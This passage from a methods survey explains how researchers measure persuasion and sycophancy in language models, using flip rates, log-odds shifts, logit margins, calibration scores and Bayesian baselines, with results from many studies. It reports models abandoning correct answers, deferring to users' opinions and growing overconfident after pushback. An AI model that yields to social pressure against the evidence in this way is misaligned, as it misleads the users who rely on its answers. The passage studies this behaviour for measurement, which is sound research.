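A high $d'$ may also reflect the quality of the arguments more than the model's ability to judge them. Someone arguing for a true answer can cite real evidence, while someone arguing for a false one has to invent it or reason badly. Tan and colleagues had a model check that each message supported its intended answer and rewrite those that failed, but people didn't rate how convincing the messages were. The choice of false answer also affects $d'$. Tan and colleagues had a model select the most plausible wrong option,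 which should produce more errors than the arbitrary options in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment.

If arguments for true answers are stronger than those for false ones, a model that responds only to a confident tone or a lot of detail could appear to recognize the truth. Researchers could have people who don't know the answers rate the arguments, and then compare arguments for true and false answers that received similar ratings. This would be a harder test than models usually face, since in ordinary use a model can legitimately reject a false argument because it is weak.

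Many moral, political and legal questions have no agreed answer, so $H$ and $F$ are undefined for them. Researchers can still argue for each side and calculate $D$ and $M$, but these values don't show whether the model responded to good reasons. The legal study instead compared stronger and weaker advocates, judging their strength by how often they won. This measures what persuades models, which may differ from what should persuade them.

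Researchers can also compare a sound argument with a corrupted version that supports the same conclusion. They can redefine $H$ as the flip rate after the sound argument and $F$ as the flip rate after the corrupted one, then repeat the test for the opposite conclusion. The named answer would be the same in both conditions, and researchers would need to know only which argument contains the planted error.

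## Measuring movement in log-odds instead of flips

A flip count misses changes in a model's probabilities that leave its preferred answer the same. Researchers who can see the probabilities can measure these changes, usually in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has about 1, and 95% has about 2.9. Probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds.

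### Reading a shift from the logits

Take a reply that begins "The answer is", where the next token will be A for New York or B for Rome. In the softmax formula, the probabilities of A and B have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other. At a temperature of 1, this leaves the difference between their logits:

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B} = x_A - x_B.$$

If the logits for A and B are 14.0 and 11.7, the difference is 2.3, so the model is about ten times as likely to write A as B.

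The log-odds shift compares the probability of one answer after the argument with its probability in the matched control:

$$\Delta L = \ln\frac{p_{\text{arg}}}{1-p_{\text{arg}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{control}}}{1-p_{\text{control}}}.$$

As with flips, the control can leave out the user's message. To measure the content effect, the control can instead replace the message with a repeated conclusion. The table shows two possible results for the model's first answer.

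| Probability in control | Probability after argument | Log-odds | Shift | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.94 → 0.85 | −2.10 | Unchanged |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.08 → −0.08 | −0.16 | Reversed |

Under greedy decoding, a flip count would include only the second case, although the shift in the first is 13 times as large.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) found movement of the first kind in eight models that rated moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. When an argument supported a position at least four steps from a model's original rating, almost no probability moved to that position, but the original rating still became less likely in every model.

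### Why evidence adds in log-odds

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence $E$ should change the probability of a hypothesis $H$. In log-odds, the rule is a sum, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) shows in a short derivation:

$$\ln\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \ln\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} + \ln\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

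The last term is the strength of the evidence. If a report is four times as likely when Rome is the right answer as when it isn't, it adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds, whatever the starting point. It would raise a probability of 50% to 80% and one of 90% to 97.3%. The first change is about four times as large in percentage points, but the evidence is equally strong in both cases. A second, independent report of the same strength would add another 1.39.

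Language models don't follow this rule exactly. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models without chat training, comparing each change in log-odds with the change implied by the model's own probabilities for the evidence. On average, the log-odds moved by only 0.30 to 0.48 units for each unit implied. Some of this shortfall may come from noise in the evidence probabilities, because noise in a predictor flattens the slope.

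Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a more specific departure in chat models. They suggested answers to arithmetic problems, without giving reasons, and tracked the log-odds of each suggestion against the correct answer. Their results roughly fit

$$L_{\text{after}} = w\,L_{\text{before}} + t,$$

where $t$ is the push from the message. Bayes' rule requires $w = 1$, but in nine open models $w$ was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their starting odds too little weight.

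As a result, the same message can produce different shifts depending on where the answer starts. With $w = 0.4$ and $t = 3$, an answer that starts at −2 shifts by 4.2, to 2.2, while one that starts at −6 shifts by 6.6, to 0.6. Log-odds remove the distortion caused by percentage points, but researchers should still compare arguments on questions with similar starting odds. They also can't assume that the combined effect of two arguments is the sum of their separate effects. In the same experiments, a second message that agreed with the first moved the models less than it would have on its own.

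### Answers close to certainty

Log-odds become unstable when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Moving from 50% to 51% changes them by 0.04, while moving from 99% to 99.9% changes them by 2.3, as does moving from 99.9% to 99.99%. If an argument lowers a probability from 99.9999% to 99.9%, the shift is −6.9, more than three times the shift from 95% to 70%, yet a user would get the same answer 999 times in a thousand. If one question in ten shifted this much and the other nine didn't move, the average shift would be −0.69.

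Very large values are common. Kawada and Kellis estimated pushes toward the suggested answer of 7 to 36 units, depending on the model, and a push of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100. Researchers can reduce the influence of extreme values by reporting the median shift, or by limiting probabilities to a range such as 0.1% to 99.9% in both conditions. They should also report the change in percentage points, which shows whether users would notice the shift.

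### Logit margins and belief push

The difference between two options' logits is called the logit margin. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, use it to define a measure of sycophancy that they call belief push. Each of their questions has two options, one of which matches an opinion that the user states. They measure the margin in favor of that option with and without the opinion, and subtract:

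$$\text{belief push} = (x_{\text{match}} - x_{\text{other}})_{\text{opinion}} - (x_{\text{match}} - x_{\text{other}})_{\text{no opinion}}.$$

If the margin rises from −1.2 to 0.6, the belief push is 1.8, and the odds of the user's option have become about six times as high. A push of zero means the user's opinion had no effect. All three open models tested moved toward the user's opinion. Instructing the models to be objective made the push 8 to 29% larger.

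The control only removes the opinion, so belief push suits a study of sycophancy but doesn't isolate the effect of an argument's content. To measure that effect, a researcher could use the same formula with an argument in the first condition and its conclusion, repeated to the same length, in the second.

With three or more options, the margin between two of them can change when probability shifts to or from a third. Say a model gives Rome 40%, New York 50% and Madrid 10%, and an argument changes this to 40%, 20% and 40%. The margin for Rome over New York rises by 0.92, although Rome is no more likely than before. The log-odds of Rome against all other answers stay the same, so a study should report both measures.

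Several tokens can stand for the same answer. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) notes that combining versions such as "A" and "a" often changes which answer is most likely. If "B" has a probability of 40%, "A" 35%, "a" 20% and "b" 5%, the most likely token is "B", but the most likely answer is A, with 55%. The researcher has to add the probabilities, since adding logits would multiply them.

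### Probabilities of whole answers

Options don't need letters if the researcher scores the full text of each answer. The log-probability of "New York City" is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Longer answers tend to score lower because every token adds a negative number. Kawada and Kellis therefore compared only answers with the same number of tokens, while *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) divides the sum by the answer's length.

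Dividing an answer's log-probability by its length can distort a shift. If an argument lowers the log-probability of a three-token answer from −1.2 to −4.2, the total falls by 3 but the average per token falls by only 1. A one-token answer with the same total fall would appear to have moved three times as far. Totals are safer for measuring movement because the researcher compares the same answer text in both conditions. The score still covers only one phrasing of the answer, so if an argument leads the model to write "NYC" instead of "New York", the model's support for New York would appear to fall.

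### Shifts caused by harmless rewrites

The paraphrase control also works with log-odds, which can be more sensitive than flips because they can shift even when the answer stays the same. The invented figures below are log-odds for New York under five wordings of the question.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
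| Argument for Rome | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Shift | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

New York remains the preferred answer throughout, so greedy decoding would show no flips. Without the argument, switching between two wordings changes the log-odds by 0.44 on average and by 0.9 at most. The argument's effect is therefore about twice the average change from rewording and equal to the largest. The effect is also similar under every wording, which is good evidence that the argument caused it.

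Wang and Koch reworded a sample of their dilemmas twice. The most likely rating was the same under all three wordings for only 50 to 75% of these dilemmas, depending on the model.

### When the first token isn't the answer

A logit margin describes the model's answer only if the model is about to give one. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) describes two ways this condition can fail. The reply may begin with something other than an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may begin with a valid letter that isn't meant as an answer, such as the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

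In early chat models, the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the option the model chose in its written reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.2% for the 70B version. A follow-up study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that when the two often disagreed, the written answers were more stable than the first-token answers under typos and reordered options.

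The problem persists in newer models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave models a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question itself. The five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion.

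Researchers often rescale the permitted options' probabilities to add up to 100%, which hides this failure. Guo and Zhang's group suggests checking their total before rescaling and treating a typical value below 50% as a warning. The scores can still be useful when the total is low. In another of the group's tests, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, but comparing the two still helped predict which of the model's answers were correct.

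Persuasion tests are especially vulnerable to probability shifting to tokens other than the answer options, because an argument can change how the reply begins. Suppose a model gives A 90%, B 5% and other tokens 5% in the control condition, but gives A 36%, B 2% and other tokens 62% after the argument. The log-odds of A fall by 2.8, but the margin between A and B doesn't change. If the other tokens begin replies such as "You're right", the model may be about to give up its answer, and the margin wouldn't show it.

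One remedy is to write the start of the model's reply so that the next token has to be an answer. Cappelletti's group used a sentence ending in "my answer is:", which raised the average accuracy of all eight models they tested. Gemma 2 9B improved from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU. In the experiment by Guo and Zhang's group, a similar opening helped three Qwen3 models rank readers more accurately, raising their score from chance (0.49) to 0.62, where 1 is perfect.

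This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires an interface that lets the researcher write part of the model's turn. It also prevents the model from refusing, hedging or reasoning first, so the result may not match what a user would see. Researchers should use the same opening in both conditions and compare a sample of the scores with full written replies. When Kawada and Kellis made such a comparison, their models wrote the suggested value in 78 to 100% of trials when its probability was above 50%, and in 2 to 7% otherwise.

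### Letter and order preferences

The margin also includes any preference for a letter or a position in the list. In *My Answer is C*, one prompt included a sample question with the answer "C". Llama 2 70B's first-token scores then favored C on about 85% of the real questions, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter.

When a question has two options, researchers can ask it with the options in both orders. If the margin for Rome is 2.0 when Rome is option A and 0.4 when it is option B, the average, 1.2, is the preference for Rome and the remaining 0.8 is the preference for A. Unlike yes/no percentages, log-odds have no floor or ceiling to distort the average, but averaging still assumes that the preference for A is equally strong in both orders.

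A constant bias cancels when we subtract the control, but an argument may strengthen or weaken the bias, so we need to run both conditions with the options in both orders. This doubles the number of runs. With four options, rotating each one through every position takes four times as many runs as using a single order. Hassani's group kept the number of runs down by balancing the letters across questions, which removes the bias from the average but not from individual questions.

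### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model has usually settled on a conclusion before it reaches the answer token, so the probability of that token is close to 100% even if the model could easily have concluded something else. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports this in models that read images as well as text. After written reasoning, answer-token probabilities became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, even when accuracy improved. Agreement between ten separately sampled answers remained a reliable guide to whether an answer was right.

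The remedy is to sample many complete reasoning traces. If $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ are $K$ independent traces for question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ is approximately

$$P(a \mid q) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(a \mid q, z_k).$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses the same kind of average to find answers that many different traces support.

If 70% of a model's reasoning traces lead to New York and 30% to Rome, each with 99.9% confidence, the model's log-odds for New York are about 0.84. A single trace would give either 6.9 or −6.9. The researcher has to average the probabilities across traces before converting to log-odds, because averaging the log-odds of the traces gives the wrong value, 2.8. The argument condition needs its own traces, because reusing those from the control would fix the conclusion in advance.

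### Models that hide their logits

Many commercial services don't return logits, and some return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Wang and Koch received the top five from GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, and none from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each missing rating a log-probability of −100, which is harmless for the changes in probability that they reported. But it would badly distort changes in log-odds, because a rating with a probability of 0.1% in one condition that dropped off the list in the other would appear to shift by about 93. It is better to report an upper bound on the missing rating's probability, since a missing token can't be more likely than the least likely token on the list.

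When a service returns no probabilities, researchers can count answers over repeated samples. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found that such frequencies separated correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as logits did. Log-odds are more demanding, because a few dozen samples can't distinguish 99% from 99.99%. If every sample agrees, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers add a small amount to each count. When $k$ of $n$ samples give the answer, a common estimate is

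$$\hat L = \ln\frac{k + 0.5}{n - k + 0.5}.$$

This smoothing makes the result depend on the sample size. If the model gives the same answer in 20 out of 20 control samples and 16 out of 20 after the argument, the shift is −2.4. With 100 out of 100 and 80 out of 100, it is −3.9, although the percentages are the same. Both conditions therefore need equal sample sizes, and a shift that starts from unanimous answers is only a rough estimate. Researchers could also ask the model to state its probabilities, as *BASIL* does, but Tran found that stated probabilities can move in the opposite direction from token probabilities.

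Wang and Koch took 20 samples from Sonnet at each step, and left Sonnet out of their third study because of the cost. With 20 samples per condition and true probabilities of 70% and 50%, the log-odds shift on one question has a standard error of about 0.66. Reducing this to 0.2 would take about 220 samples per condition. Averaging over 200 questions reduces the sampling error to about 0.05 with only 20 samples per condition, but it doesn't remove the distortion from smoothing. If each reasoning trace is 2,000 tokens long, a 200-question study of this kind would generate 16 million tokens for one argument condition and one control. Reading logits would take 400 one-token replies.

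## Confidence, calibration and how far the evidence should move a model

A log-odds shift measures how far an argument moved a model's probabilities, but not whether they should have moved that far. Researchers judge that by two standards. One is calibration, which requires, for example, that a model be right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The other is Bayes' rule, which gives the change in probability that a piece of evidence justifies.

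### Answers, confidence and calibration

An argument can change a model's answer, its confidence in the answer, or its calibration, and each can change without the others. If a model's confidence that the answer is New York falls from 90% to 60%, its answer is still New York. One question can't show whether the model's calibration improved, because calibration depends on how often the model is right across all the answers it gives with 60% confidence.

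The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into $K$ bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{confidence}(B_k)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_k|$ is the number of answers in bin $k$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

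$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. In the invented example below, a model answers 100 questions again, with and without an argument.

| | Control | After the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that flipped | 10 | 10 |
| 50 less confident answers | 60% confident, 60% right | 80% confident, 60% right |
| 50 more confident answers | 90% confident, 90% right | 95% confident, 90% right |
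| ECE | 0 | 0.125 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.186 |

The flip rate and accuracy are the same in both conditions, so a flip count would show no effect. But the argument made the model overconfident, especially in the answers it was least sure of.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence is uninformative. If this model, which is right 75% of the time, gave every answer 75% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would no longer help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.188, which is worse than the control's. ECE is also above zero by chance in small samples. With 195 answers spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically score about 0.07.

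### Temperature scaling

A model's raw probabilities are often too extreme. Temperature scaling corrects this by changing the temperature in the softmax formula. Researchers choose the temperature that minimizes expected calibration error (ECE) on a separate set of questions with known answers. Kumaran and colleagues used 40,000 latitude questions to set the temperature at 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. With two options, this divides the log-odds by 3.3, so raw log-odds of 6.6 (a probability of 99.9%) become 2.0 (88%). After scaling, Gemma had an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.15.

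Temperature scaling doesn't change which option is most likely, so it has no effect on flips under greedy decoding. But it divides every log-odds shift by 3.3, so researchers who report shifts should state whether they scaled the logits. They should also use the same temperature before and after the argument, because fitting a new one afterward could hide the miscalibration they want to measure.

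### Calibration before and after pushback

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three open models factual questions and then sent them persuasive messages. Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over several ways of measuring confidence, rose by about 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.03 for Gemma 2 9B.

Tran also tested Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions from TriviaQA but found a different pattern. Both studies measured the model's stated confidence, the average likelihood of the tokens in its answer, and "P(True)", the probability the model assigns, when asked, to its own answer being true.

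| Confidence measure | ECE before, Tran | ECE after, Tran | ECE before, Zhang | ECE after, Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The studies agree only about likelihood. The fall in ECE for stated confidence in Tran's experiment isn't much of an improvement, because the model's stated confidence remained far below its accuracy, averaging 28% when accuracy was 59% and 10% when accuracy was 44%. Stated confidence may not measure correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it better predicted whether a model would later give or withhold an answer than whether the answer was right.

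Before-and-after figures also need a control, since confidence can change even when nobody argues with the model. In Tran's control, the user asks the model to answer again and to change its answer only if it is sure it was wrong. The table shows the average change in each measure, in percentage points.

| Confidence measure | Asked again | After the user argued for a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
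| Stated confidence | −10 | −17 | −7 |
| Likelihood | +14 | +2 | −12 |
| P(True) | +1 | −26 | −27 |

All three measures show a fall after persuasion once the control is subtracted. Before that subtraction, likelihood rose slightly while the other two fell.

Asking the model again made its likelihoods about as overconfident on average as persuasion did, though for a different reason. In Tran's control, where the user only asked again, likelihood rose by 14 points and accuracy fell by 2.5, which moved the gap between them by 16.5 points toward overconfidence. After persuasion, likelihood rose by 2 points and accuracy fell by 15, a total of 17. Zhang's group had no neutral follow-up, so some of the increase in its figures may also have come from asking twice. Tran's control isn't perfectly neutral, because it discourages changes. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026)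 instead uses follow-ups that ask for elaboration without agreeing or disagreeing.

Another approach is to track the model's confidence in particular options. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions with and without a false claim from a supposed expert. The claim lowered GPT-4's average confidence in the right answer by 51 points and raised its confidence in the expert's answer by 69. The paper concludes that GPT-4 often defends wrong answers with more certainty than it had in the right ones. But the probabilities of the four options add up to 100%, so the 18-point difference must have come from the two remaining options. These changes don't show that GPT-4 was surer of its new answer than of its old one.

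Sycophancy and miscalibration don't always go together. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a model to be sycophantic raised its ECE by only 0.006, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.38).

### How far should advice move a model?

Suppose a model is 80% confident that New York is further north than Rome, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks Rome. The adviser would pick Rome 30% of the time if New York were the right answer and 70% of the time if Rome were. By Bayes' rule, the probability of New York should become

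$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 63\%.$$

The model should keep its answer but be less confident in it. With two options, it should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The calculation assumes that the 80% is well calibrated and that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently.

If the adviser had picked New York, the probability should have risen by only 10 points, to 90%, compared with the 17-point fall that disagreement justifies. The two shifts are the same size in log-odds. A model that moves more percentage points after criticism than after agreement therefore isn't necessarily biased.

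### Gemma compared with an ideal observer

Kumaran's group could apply this standard to Gemma because each prompt included the adviser's accuracy. Starting from Gemma's confidence in its first answer, the group calculated how confident an ideal Bayesian observer would be in that answer after the advice, then compared this with Gemma's actual confidence. In the results below, positive scores mean overconfidence relative to the ideal observer and negative scores mean underconfidence.

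| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Same option | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposite option | −0.300 | 0.086 |

The group calculated the score bin by bin, like ECE, but kept the sign of each difference. The signed differences add up to the same total regardless of the bins, so the score is Gemma's average confidence minus the ideal observer's.

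The group called Gemma almost perfectly calibrated at baseline because its score was 0.001. That score compares Gemma with the ideal observer, while the ECE of 0.09 measures its calibration against the right answers. Neutral advice contains no information, so the ideal observer keeps the initial confidence. The 0.001 therefore shows that Gemma's average confidence barely changed when it answered again, although changes on individual questions could have canceled out.

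Gemma's confidence was 21 points too high when it could see its own first answer, even though that answer gave it no new information about latitudes. When the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was 30 points too low. The combination closest to a usual persuasion test, a visible answer and opposing advice, produced a score of 0.086, which looks fairly accurate only because two large errors offset each other.

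The group also divided each change in confidence by the ideal change. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice had 2.58 times the ideal effect and agreeing advice had 1.10 times. In the New York example, a fall 2.58 times the ideal size would leave the model 37% confident, so it would switch when it should have kept its answer. The ratio isn't a fixed property of Gemma, because it also depends on the adviser's accuracy. It can't exceed 1 if the adviser is always right, since ideal confidence then falls to zero after opposing advice, and it is undefined if the adviser is right half the time, since the ideal change is then zero.

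The confidence at which Gemma stopped switching is easier to interpret. An ideal observer switches when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy, but Gemma still switched when its confidence was much higher.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss. Gemma still usually switched its answer when such an adviser disagreed and Gemma's confidence was below 77%, which is strong evidence that contradiction alone affected it.

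### Separating the user from the opinion

Most users don't state how often they are right, and many questions have no agreed answer. *BASIL* adapts the Bayesian standard to these cases, with tasks such as predicting how a conversation will end or judging whether an action is moral. A model estimates the probability of an outcome after reading a piece of evidence. The neutral condition includes no opinion. The third-party condition adds a named person's belief that the outcome will occur, and the user condition presents that belief as the user's own, with "I believe". The figures below are average changes in log-odds toward the stated opinion.

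| Model | Neutral to third party | Third party to user | Neutral to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.398 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.551 |

About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, so a study without the third-party condition would have greatly overstated its sycophancy. Llama shifted only when the opinion was the user's.

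The total shifts aren't necessarily excessive, because an opinion can be evidence. On a yes/no question, the opinion of someone who is right 60% of the time justifies a log-odds shift of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, which is about how far GPT-4o-mini moved. Shifting more for the user's opinion than for a stranger's is harder to justify, but it could be reasonable if the user knows more about the situation. The third-party condition may also remove some of the effect of the user's own opinion, since mentioning only one person's opinion may suggest that the user shares it.

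### When social pressure reduces error

*BASIL* also checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. The model gives separate estimates of the outcome's probability before the evidence, and of how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should reach after reading the evidence. If a model gives the outcome a 40% chance and estimates the evidence's probability at 60% if the outcome occurs and 20% if it doesn't, the derived probability is

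$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 67\%.$$

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 67%. The model gives a probability of 55% after reading it, and 65% when the user adds "I believe this will happen." Its error has fallen from 12 points to 2, although the user gave no reason. The model updated too little on the evidence, and social pressure happened to push it in the right direction, which *BASIL* calls a compensatory distortion.

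To test for this, *BASIL* separated cases where the model's neutral estimate was below the derived probability from cases where it was above. The figures are changes in root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1, so −0.10 is a reduction of 10 percentage points.

| Model | Started too low | Started too high | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.104 | +0.097 | −0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.091 | +0.032 | +0.004 |
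| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.087 | +0.213 | +0.037 |

The signs in the first two columns largely result from how *BASIL* selected the cases, because both columns include only cases in which the model moved toward the user's opinion. Raising an estimate that is already too high must increase the error, while raising one that is too low reduces the error unless it overshoots by more than the original shortfall. The sizes are informative, but the pattern of signs isn't independent evidence about how models reason, so a smaller error after a user gives an opinion doesn't show better reasoning.

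The derived probabilities are also unreliable, because small errors in the estimates can change them a lot. In the example, if the model's estimate of the evidence's probability when the outcome doesn't occur had been 10% instead of 20%, the result would have been 80%. At 30%, it would have been 57%. Even in the neutral condition, the root-mean-square difference between GPT-4o-mini's answers and its derived probabilities was 0.20. The user's opinion changed this error by far less than that. Mistral 7B's total log-odds shift was 0.641 when *BASIL* asked for one estimate at temperature zero, but 0.171 when *BASIL* sampled five estimates at a higher temperature.

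Even perfect estimates would test only whether the model is coherent. A model that starts out 95% sure of something false can follow Bayes' rule exactly and remain badly wrong. The derived probability also leaves out the user's opinion, so a justified response to that opinion can count as an error.

### Asking for confidence can change the result

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model is harder to persuade when it states its confidence, as some psychological research suggests people are. They ran their persuasion test on six models, with and without asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. They defined robustness as 100% minus the share of all questions on which a model abandoned a correct answer.

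Asking models for their confidence lowered average robustness in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by an average of 18.7 points, and Qwen 2.5-72B's fell in every condition. But Mistral 7B's rose by 36.3 points on one set of factual questions, so no single correction fits every model and dataset.

The comparison can't show that asking for confidence made models more persuadable, because it has no condition with that request but no persuasion. The request may simply have made their answers less consistent. It could also have changed how many answers were right at the start. The measure counts losses as a share of all questions, so a model that starts with fewer right answers has fewer to lose and can look more robust.

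Researchers can avoid the problem by asking for confidence in a separate copy of the conversation, so that neither the request nor the reply affects the final answer. Kumaran's group avoided it by reading confidence from the logits, which added nothing to the transcript.

### Less sycophancy can mean less updating

If models treat a user's opinion as evidence, making them resist users may also make them resist good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested that premise in Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). The prompts attributed suggested answers to either the user or another source. Models adopted wrong answers more often when a credible source suggested them than when the user did, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose.

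The results were also similar whether the model was told that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence that the models weren't seeking the user's approval. It is only weak evidence about training, though, because a habit that models learned by pleasing users could persist even when no user will see the answer.

Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so neither model's rates are clearly better. By the Bayesian standard, the right rate depends on how reliable each source is and how confident the model was. Prompts that warned models only about users' suggestions also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

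*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found a similar tradeoff in training. It trained four small open models to keep right answers under pressure, to correct wrong answers after reading a reference note, or to do both. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known subjects.

| Training and dataset | Right answers lost under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a note |
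|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure, EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 |
| Both, EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Resist pressure, PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 |
| Both, PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 |

On EX-FEVER, training only for resistance reduced good corrections by more percentage points than it reduced bad changes. On PopQA, the same training increased good corrections and reduced bad changes. The tradeoff therefore isn't inevitable, but developers should test for it. Training for both goals worked less well on some other models. Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave in even before training, lost right answers more often on three of the four datasets after the combined training.

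Before training, all four models corrected fewer errors when the note's content appeared as the user's own view, by an average of 7 to 15 points. We would expect the opposite if they were only trying to please the user.

A model that corrects its answer after reading a note may have copied the answer from the note without weighing the evidence. In Tran's experiments, a retrieved sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67 to 76% of persistent errors, while one that didn't contain it corrected 2 to 12%. Sentences that contain the answer usually provide better evidence, so the difference could reflect better evidence, copying or both. Testing a note that mentions the answer without supporting it would help separate these explanations.

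## Whether the new answer carries over to other questions and settings

A changed answer can pass every control described so far and still be compliance, meaning that the model gives the answer that seems expected in the conversation. Suppose a model switches from New York to Rome far more often after an argument than after a placebo text, however the researcher words the question. The argument's reasons had an effect, but a model that treats a well-argued message as a stronger hint about what the user wants to hear would behave the same way.

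A model's explanation of its new answer isn't enough to show whether its belief changed. In the conversation logs of *Challenging the Evaluator*, models that adopted the user's answer seldom apologized and instead altered or dropped their original reasoning to fit it. Researchers therefore need to test the model on more than the disputed question. If a belief is a disposition to answer in a certain way, a change of belief should also show up when the question, the audience or the task changes.

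### What "lasting" means when the weights don't change

Reading an argument doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The argument affects later answers only while it, or something written in response to it, remains in the context. Some assistants save notes from one conversation for use in later ones, but those notes are then part of the new context. In a fresh session without such notes, the model returns to its old answer. This doesn't show that the new answer was insincere, because the same would happen after a valid proof. A change therefore counts as lasting if it still holds later in the same context, after the conversation has moved on.

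Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps a new position on controversial topics. The model stated its position, read a persuasive message for the other side and stated its position again. It then answered eight unrelated questions and stated its position a third time. The table shows how often the position changed and stayed changed.

| Model | Control without persuasion | Appeal to authority |
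|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 75.0% |

GPT-4.1 nano appeared to be lastingly persuaded in 69.4% of trials, but the appeal to authority added only 18 points to the control rate. Random sampling alone can't explain the control figures, because a model answering by coin toss would show this pattern in 25% of trials. Something else in the procedure must have changed the answers.

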